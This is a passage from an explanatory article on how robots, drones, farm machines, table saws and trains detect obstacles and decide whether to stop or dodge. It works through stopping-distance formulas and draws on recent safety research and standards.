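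False braking is the hardest objection to answer. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but a separate brake adds its own to those of the main software, because either system can stop the car. A robotaxi also has no driver to override a false alarm by pressing the accelerator. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 over unexpected hard braking, after motorcyclists ran into the back of two of its cars. Those incidents do not show which part of the software triggered the braking.

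In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these collisions to false braking, but they show the risk of being hit from behind when a car stops unexpectedly. That risk makes Uber's one-second delay easier to understand, though the company could have had the car brake moderately during that second instead of not at all.

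After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. That is encouraging, but Uber was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where a car can wait much longer before it has to brake.

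## Robots and other machines

Other machines also have to stop for people, but their tasks can differ from a car's in ways that change how much they need to know. Three questions bring out the differences:

- Is a stop always a safe stop?
- Must the machine avoid everything solid?
- Can it stop within the distance it senses?

For a car in town, the answer to each of these questions is usually yes. The exceptions include a driver following too closely, an empty box in the road and a child who runs out at the last moment. For Brooks's slow office robots, the answer was almost always yes.

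### Factory arms and the safety scanner

Factories traditionally kept robot arms behind fences because the arms can injure people. A safety laser scanner can replace the fence where people and robots share a workspace. It sweeps a laser beam through a horizontal plane near the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects the beam in each direction. The scanner signals the robot to stop if anything inside a stored boundary reflects the beam, whether it is a leg, a trolley or a dropped box.

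*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes workplaces with two protective zones, one inside the other. The robot stops when someone enters the inner zone. When someone is in the outer zone, the robot's speed is proportional to that person's distance from the inner zone, so it runs at half speed when the person is halfway between the two boundaries. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring.

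The inner zone has to be large enough for the robot to stop before a person can reach it. In 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out how to calculate this protective separation distance. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, had only listed the method, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The 2025 edition incorporates the specification's content.

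Let v be the robot's speed, t its reaction time and T the time it then takes to brake to a standstill at a constant rate. Bajrami and colleagues use a formula equivalent to this one, with distances in metres and times in seconds:

separation distance = vt + 1.6 (t + T) + vT/2 + C

For a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, the terms are:

| Term | What it covers | Distance |
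|---|---|---|
| vt | the robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| 1.6 (t + T) | a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s until it has stopped | 0.64 m |
| vT/2 | the robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | measurement error, and how far a body can reach in before the scanner detects it | added to the total |

The total is 0.89 metres, excluding the margin C. The person's movement accounts for 72 percent of it, whereas most of a car's stopping distance comes from its speed.

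The formula treats everyone as walking straight at the robot, so the system does not have to predict people's movements. This assumption is practical for a factory robot, though not for a car on a busy street, because the robot needs less than a metre of clearance and few people come that close. Stopping an arm bolted to the floor is also nearly always safe, unless it has already trapped someone.

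The arm has to touch the parts it works on, so engineers place the zone where nothing solid except people should normally be. They also rely on knowing who will be there. In 0.4 seconds, a child running at 10 km/h covers 1.11 metres instead of 0.64 metres, so the example distance would be too short. Hartmann and colleagues note that the part of the standard for robot manufacturers excludes service robots intended for interaction with the public.

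### What the stops cost

A faster robot needs a larger zone. With the same reaction time and brakes, the example robot needs a zone of 0.49 metres at 0.5 metres per second and 1.92 metres at 2 metres per second. But a larger zone also makes the robot stop for more people who are only walking past. If 60 people an hour walk through the zone and each stops the robot for five seconds, it loses 8 percent of its working time.

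Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75 percent said that safety standards limited the performance of collaborative robots. They also cite a controller that continually adjusts the safety zone to the robot's movement, which cut total task time by up to 60.8 percent compared with a fixed zone. But such controllers have mostly run in simulations or laboratories, where the system already knows the person's position.

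In one method, a camera records a robot's surroundings over several shifts, and software tracks each person and classifies them as working with the robot or just passing. The software then replays the recorded paths against each possible zone and counts the stops it would have caused. It recommends the zone that best balances time lost to stops against time lost to running slowly.

In one factory, this reduced the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. Output rose by 9 percent on average across the two workplaces tested, but two workplaces are too small a sample to predict the gain elsewhere. The team found no other companies willing to take part. Changing a safety system that has already passed its acceptance tests means repeating the risk assessment, and some companies also worried about data protection.

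The labels in this method only help engineers choose the zone. A safety engineer has to approve the recommendation, and the scanner still stops the robot for everyone. If the software mistakes a worker for a passer-by, the recommended zone may therefore be less productive, but the robot will still stop. The participating companies allowed the camera to be installed only on the condition that the labels were kept separate from the stopping function.

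*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid unnecessary stops by predicting the person's movement, including acceleration, while the robot brakes. Errors in acceleration make such predictions unreliable over the 1.4 seconds a car may need to stop. But over the 0.4 seconds the example robot needs, an error of 1 m/s² shifts the predicted position by only 8 centimetres.

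The 2025 standard also covers robots that may touch people. Under this approach, called power and force limiting, engineers must measure the force and pressure of possible contacts and keep them within limits for the human body. A robot that meets these limits does not have to stop before every contact. The engineers determine in advance which parts of the body the robot could hit, so it does not need to recognise them while it is operating.

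### Robots that move around

A warehouse vehicle carries its scanner, and the scanner's zone has to be longer than the vehicle's stopping distance. If the vehicle reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs about 1.4 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s, but only about 0.2 metres from 0.5 m/s. It can therefore use a shorter zone when it slows down to collect a pallet, which it has to approach and touch.

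A warehouse vehicle stops for a pallet left in the aisle just as it would for a person. Identifying the obstacle becomes useful after the stop, because the vehicle can wait for a person, who will probably move away, but should find another route around a pallet. It can take several seconds to decide, since it is already standing still.

Stopping is harder for a humanoid robot, which has to keep its balance and may fall if it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot working behind a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when something breaks a beam. The distance from the curtain to the robot depends on how long the robot takes to stop, which varies with its balancing software and where it is in its stride.

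The researchers therefore had to base the distance on the longest stopping time they measured, and they do not claim that the complete robot meets their target safety level. A humanoid may also be walking towards the curtain when someone enters, so they limited its speed and where it could walk. Detecting the person is the easy part here, but what happens after the stop command is uncertain.

### Drones that have to dodge

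A drone would fall if it switched off its motors. A quadrotor, which has four propellers, can brake and hover, but hovering drains its battery and does not protect it from something flying towards it. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover. A drone therefore has to dodge in many situations.

Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, calculated how fast a robot can fly towards a stationary obstacle and still get around it without slowing down. Let R be the distance at which it detects the obstacle, t its latency, s the sideways distance it has to move and a its sideways acceleration. The drone accelerates sideways over half the distance s and brakes over the other half, and each half takes √(s/a). It has to finish before it reaches the obstacle, so:

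highest speed = R / (t + 2√(s/a))

Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, applied this formula to the camera latencies from the 2019 work. They assumed a detection range of 2 metres, a sideways movement of 0.8 metres and an acceleration of 10 m/s². The last column repeats the calculation for an extremely powerful drone:

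| Sensor | Latency | Highest speed at 10 m/s² | Highest speed at 200 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single camera | 26 ms | 3.38 m/s | 13.1 m/s |
| Stereo camera | 17 ms | 3.43 m/s | 13.9 m/s |
| Event camera | 7 ms | 3.49 m/s | 15.0 m/s |

At ordinary acceleration, the event camera raises the safe speed by only 3 percent because the sideways movement takes 570 milliseconds, far longer than any of the latencies. Doubling the detection range would double the safe speed. Latency matters more for a drone that can move aside very quickly. According to Drone Below's *Event Cameras Help Autonomous Drones Duck and Dive* (2019), the original analysis found a gain of about 12 percent for a quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 20. The most powerful quadrotors at the time had a ratio of about 10.

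A quadrotor must tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and the formula leaves out the time this takes. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) extends the analysis to include that time, which makes differences in sensor latency matter even less.

Braking is still the better response at low speed. A drone that can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, both when braking and when moving sideways, needs 0.4 seconds to move 0.8 metres aside if it does not have to stop its sideways movement by then. At 5 metres per second, it travels 2 metres forward in that time but could brake to a hover in 1.25 metres. The two distances are equal at 8 metres per second, and above that speed dodging takes less room.

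Dodging requires more information than braking. A car that brakes in its lane has to detect what is ahead, while a drone that moves aside also has to check that the space beside it is empty. The drone can avoid an obstacle without identifying it as a ball or a bird, but it may still crash into a branch that it failed to detect beside its path.

### Balls thrown at drones

In *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras*, Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza (2020) used an event camera to help a drone avoid fast-moving objects. When the drone turns, the whole background moves across the camera's view and produces events, so the software corrects for the drone's rotation before it looks for clusters of events caused by an approaching object. According to Mandaokar and Rinner, the software collected events over 10 ms and processed each batch in 3.5 ms, and the drone began to dodge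 at a distance of about 3 metres. An object approaching at 10 metres per second covers that distance in 0.3 seconds.

Mandaokar and Rinner built a 2-kilogram quadrotor that uses radar instead of an event camera. Its small onboard computer takes 13.65 ms to process each radar measurement, but the drone dodges from much farther away. When it hovered outdoors, it reacted to thrown balls at an average distance of 8.2 to 9.5 metres, depending on the ball. The event camera is about 10 ms faster, but they calculate that a ball gets only 15 centimetres closer in that time at the highest closing speed they tested, 14.6 metres per second.

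The drone avoided the ball in all 20 indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres. This is a good result, though a system that failed 5 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding 59 times in a row. In a separate test with the drone stationary on the ground, the system signalled a dodge in 89 percent of 390 throws. With the smallest ball in smoke, this fell to 70 percent. The indoor flights used only the largest ball, which the system had detected most reliably.

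Most of the delay came from deciding to act. Indoors, the median time from first tracking the ball to triggering the dodge was 61 ms, more than four times the processing time for one measurement. Frequent measurements helped the system react in time. When the researchers replayed 300 throws with a third of the radar data, it reacted early enough to guarantee clearance in 183 of them, down from 283 with all the data.

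The drone can react this quickly partly because its software discards anything moving over the ground at less than 1 metre per second, which suppresses false alarms. Mandaokar and Rinner say that this removes stationary objects and slow ones such as walking people. Early car radars used a similar filter and so missed stopped cars. A drone that relied on this system alone could avoid a ball but still fly into a wall. The system therefore shows that detection without identification works for fast objects in open air, but not for obstacles in general.

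### Crops, wood and skin

A combine harvester has to drive into standing wheat. The crop rises from the ground, fills the space ahead and grows in the camera's view as the machine approaches, so geometric tests would classify it as an obstacle. The harvester can't work if it stops for every obstacle, so it has to distinguish the crop from a person standing or lying in it.

The software can stop unless it recognises what is ahead as crop, or continue unless it recognises a person. The first rule is stricter, and mistakes under it mostly cause unnecessary stops. A harvester that moves at 2 metres per second for ten hours, checks the crop once per metre and misjudges one check in 10,000 will stop unnecessarily about seven times a day. Nobody is likely to run into it from behind, but if it has no driver, someone may have to check the camera or walk across the field each time.

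A machine that stops only when its software recognises a person avoids most unnecessary stops but puts people at risk when plants hide them. At 2 m/s, a machine that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s² can stop within 1.7 metres. Its sensors can easily cover that distance on open ground, but perhaps not through dense plants, so slowing down helps more than a longer-range sensor.

*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) covers detecting people around a mobile robot in orchards. The robot was to make a safety stop if a person was in a vulnerable position. Slowing down was expected to shorten the stopping distance and give the safety controller more time to process sensor data.

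The project considered four ways to find people. Two used cameras, one of them with a stereo pair, and a third used neural networks on lidar data. The simplest looked for strong lidar reflections from the strips on high-visibility clothing, then used the same sensor to measure the distance. Leaves and branches reflect less light than the strips, so the system can tell people from plants without recognising a human shape.

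Reflective clothing may have hidden the human outline from some cars in the night tests, but the orchard method detects the reflective strips themselves. It works only if everyone wears them, which a farm employer can require but a carmaker cannot. The machine would need another sensor to detect a visitor without a vest.

A robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light can injure people without touching them, so a safe stop includes switching off the lamps. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) reports that the riskiest situation is a person approaching unnoticed from the side while the robot moves from one row to the next.

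A sensor that detects a person between low strawberry plants may well fail in tall maize, so test results from one farm field may not apply to another. VDMA, the German machinery industry association, has a working group on tests for sensors that detect people. Its list of relevant conditions includes the type of crop, the soil and the shape of the field, according to *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025).

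A table saw is the simplest case of the harvester's problem, because it has to cut wood but stop for skin. Some saws do this by sending a weak electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity far better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal and triggers a brake that stops the blade within a few milliseconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 2.5 millimetres in 5 milliseconds, which usually means a small cut instead of a lost finger.

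The saw stops for a hand without identifying it as one. It also stops for a sausage, which is why demonstrators use one, and very wet wood can set it off. A single measurement is enough because it separates what the blade may cut from what it must not. The reflective strips in the orchard serve the same purpose. When no such measurement is available, the machine has to identify objects by shape.

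### Trains that cannot stop in time

A train's path is much easier to predict than a car's because the rails fix it, but a train needs a long distance to stop. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) reports braking distances of up to 1,000 metres for trains and a range of 250 to 500 metres for lidar. Cameras can see farther but do not measure distance directly, and a bend or a cutting can block the view of any sensor on the train.

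Suppose a train needs 1,000 metres to stop from 140 km/h. If it detects a car on the track 500 metres ahead and brakes immediately, it will hit the car at 99 km/h. If it detects the car at 250 metres, it will hit it at 121 km/h. To be able to stop within 500 metres, the train could never travel faster than 99 km/h, and to stop within 250 metres, never faster than 70 km/h.

Even with a sensor range of several kilometres, a train could not reliably avoid hitting people. At 140 km/h, it covers 1,000 metres in about 26 seconds, while a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 36 metres. Anyone within 36 metres of the track could therefore be on it when the train arrives, and no method can predict a person's steps that far ahead. Railways depend instead on fences, barriers and signals to keep the track clear.

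Sensors beside the track can give more warning at level crossings. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) surveys such systems, which are most useful on quiet lines where a bridge or tunnel would cost too much. Wire loops in the ground detect only metal, so they can detect a car but not a person, while cameras can distinguish a human figure.

*Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) reports a field test of one such system in a forested area in March 2026. A motion sensor triggered a camera, and software classified what it showed:

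| Classified as | Events |
|---|---|
| People | 42 |
| Cattle, horses and other animals | 15 |
| Elephants | 8 |
| Fallen branches and other obstructions | 12 |
| Harmless background | 20 |

The researchers report that the system classified all 97 events correctly and delivered all 77 danger alerts by radio over 1 kilometre. But they counted only events that had triggered the motion sensor, so the results do not show how many people or animals the system missed. A tree that had fallen before the system was switched on might never trigger the sensor.

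The radio range also leaves little time to check an alert. If a train needs 1 kilometre to stop and receives the alert 1 kilometre from the obstacle, it has to brake at once. At 140 km/h, each second spent checking the alert adds 39 metres to the stopping distance. The system would need a relay farther up the line to leave time to decide whether to brake.

A train also does not have to stop for everything on the track. It can run over a small branch with little risk, whereas an emergency stop delays passengers and may knock over those who are standing. Identifying the obstacle helps because some obstacles, such as an elephant, can derail a train. A stopped train is usually safe because signals keep other trains away, but stopping in a tunnel is dangerous if the train is on fire.

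A driverless train also has to notice when it has hit something, which the Cruise car in San Francisco failed to do properly. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) describes tests with microphones and vibration sensors near the front wheels of a freight wagon, meant to detect an object as the wheels run over it. Laser sensors pointing at the rail should detect the object a few moments earlier. That is far too late for the train to stop before reaching it, but the train can still brake, call for help and warn other trains.

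The answers to the three questions differ widely between machines:

| Machine | Is a stop always safe? | Must it avoid everything solid? | Can it stop within the distance it senses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Yes, unless it has already trapped someone | Yes, inside the scanner's zone | Yes, because engineers size the zone for it |
| Warehouse vehicle | Nearly always | Yes, except the load it collects | Yes, if the zone lengthens with speed |
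| Humanoid robot | No, it may fall | Yes, except what it handles | Only if its longest stopping time is known |
| Drone | No, and something may still fly into it | Yes | At low speed; at higher speeds it may have to dodge |
| Farm machine | Usually, if it also switches off hazards such as lamps | No, it drives through crops | At low speed, unless plants hide the person |
| Table saw | Yes | No, it has to cut wood | No, it stops only after contact, but within millimetres |
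| Train | Usually, but not on fire in a tunnel | No, it can run over small objects | Not at high speed |
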